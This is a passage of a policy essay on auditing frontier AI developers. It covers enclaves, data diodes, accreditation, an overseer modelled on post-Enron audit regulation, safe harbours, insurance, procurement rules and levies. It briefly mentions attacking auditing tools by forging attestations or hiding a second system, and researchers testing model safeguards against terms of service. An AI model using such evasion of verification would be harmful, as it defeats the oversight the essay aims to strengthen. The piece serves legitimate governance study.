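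| Accreditation of auditors | Raises B if customers trust the credential | Evaluators or those who fund their training | Evaluators have formed a forum and published a first standard |
| An overseer of auditors | Raises B by making reports more credible | Several governments and other funders | A design modelled on financial auditing |
| Safe harbours | Makes it harder to avoid bad findings by refusing an audit | Nobody directly, though injured people could lose out if the rules are badly drafted | Common practice for flaws in ordinary software |
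| Clearer insurance | Raises B | Developers and their customers, through premiums | Some AI policies and a proposed underwriting standard |
| Government procurement rules | Raises B | Developers first, then perhaps taxpayers through higher prices | The US government's CAISI is studying confidential evaluations, which could inform such rules |

### Making access cheaper and safer

Brundage and colleagues recommend research to extend enclaves to frontier models and to develop ways to prove how a company used its computing power. They also recommend research on data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. A data centre could use one to send an auditor a small, agreed signal around the clock, for example to confirm that its chips are still running an audited model and not training a new one. Nobody could use the same connection to send commands into the data centre.

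Brundage and colleagues also want independent teams to attack the auditing tools, for instance by forging attestations or hiding a second system. This would be a good use of public money, because no single evaluator could justify the expense but every later user would benefit from the repairs. Brundage and colleagues ask pilot projects to publish what failed as well as what worked. This would reduce the disadvantage of going first only if later developers had helped pay for the pilots.

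Hurel and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared standards for providing that access securely, and update both as threats, laws and testing methods change. Common terms would save time in negotiations, since even "grey-box" currently means different things to different people. Shared standards would let an evaluator prepare for several developers at once. These measures would help developers that already want an audit, but a developer that fears the findings could adopt the common terms and still refuse an audit.

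The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues covers AI security as a whole. The experts' ten most important priorities include confidential computing, partnerships between governments and AI companies (sixth), and protocols for auditing AI companies (seventh). The partnerships directly address the gap between B and E because they could pay for protection that no company would buy on its own. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the damage could extend far beyond the developer, so taxpayers have some reason to share the cost of preventing the theft.

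Governments should attach conditions to public funding for enclaves. Otherwise, a developer could use a publicly funded enclave to protect its weights from theft and never let outside evaluators use it. A grant could require the developer to accept outside test questions in the enclave within, say, a year. Both the partnerships and the auditing protocols could bring business to Irregular, the security company that employs three of the authors. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check whether such interests had shaped the recommendations.

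### Making auditors easier to trust

Accreditation would give auditors a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. This would ease the shortage of evaluators and give developers some assurance that the people handling their secrets are competent.

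Eight organisations, including METR, AVERI and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers topics such as evaluators' independence, access and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A published standard makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, because it can point out that its competitors have agreed to refuse them too. But Gujarat's dishonest auditors were also certified, and a credential helps much less if the developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator who holds one.

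Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an overseer that could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the board that the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to supervise the auditors of public companies. Several governments could appoint and remove the AI overseer's members, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation. The overseer could have a second auditor repeat some audits, much as the technical agency repeated readings in Gujarat.

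A weakness of the American model is that companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it. They also cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. An overseer can catch a dishonest audit, but having someone other than the company pay the auditor would remove much of the temptation to produce one.

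A safe harbour would protect auditors and independent researchers who test in good faith, follow agreed rules, disclose problems responsibly and take no confidential material. Without one, an auditor with a small budget could face a ruinous lawsuit if its report caused a developer's share price to fall. Independent researchers often have to break the terms of service to test a model's safeguards, and may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Developers can promise most of this protection in their own terms without waiting for legislation, as many companies do for people who report security flaws.

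If independent researchers could find and publish the same faults as official auditors, developers would gain less by refusing an official audit, although the audit would cost just as much. Faults that only white-box access reveals would remain hidden.

Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. They are also wary of a proposal to protect developers themselves from lawsuits if they accept audits. A broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would raise B, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons to make a model safe, and could encourage the behaviour that audits are supposed to discourage.

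### Creating demand

Many older insurance policies don't make clear whether they cover harm from AI. Insurers often need government approval to exclude a risk, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, whichever way they rule. If a policy covers harm from AI, the insurer has a reason to ask for evidence of safety. If it excludes that harm, businesses know they need separate cover, and a specialist insurer can ask for an audit before selling it. Businesses that use a model would then pass this pressure on to the company that developed it.

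Insurance works best for ordinary failures, such as an AI system deleting a customer's files, because insurers see enough of them to learn what they cost. A catastrophe caused by a new frontier model has no comparable history, and the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the use of AI systems better than the deeper uncertainties of developing them. Insurance therefore leaves out many of the risks for which secure, white-box audits would be most useful.

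Governments can act faster as customers. A health or defence ministry could refuse to buy an AI service unless an accredited auditor had examined the model to a stated level. It could also require that the auditor be able to put secret questions to the model, which would give the developer a commercial reason to install an enclave. Huawei's inspection centre shows how much a supplier may accept to stay in a market that a government controls. Developers that don't sell to governments would feel no direct pressure, and an agency that urgently wanted the best model might waive its rule.

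Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before choosing a way to pay auditors, but they mention insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as possible sources of funding. They want progress by the end of 2026.

A levy as small as 0.1% of revenue would collect at least $500,000 a year from each developer covered by the Illinois law, which is within the estimated price range of a limited audit. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $10 million, enough for several million dollars of deeper work and something towards shared tools. The fund could also choose the auditors and pay for repeat checks, as in Gujarat, where the regulator already had the power to require audits. AI companies could set up such a fund voluntarily, but each would then be paying for an auditor it couldn't dismiss.
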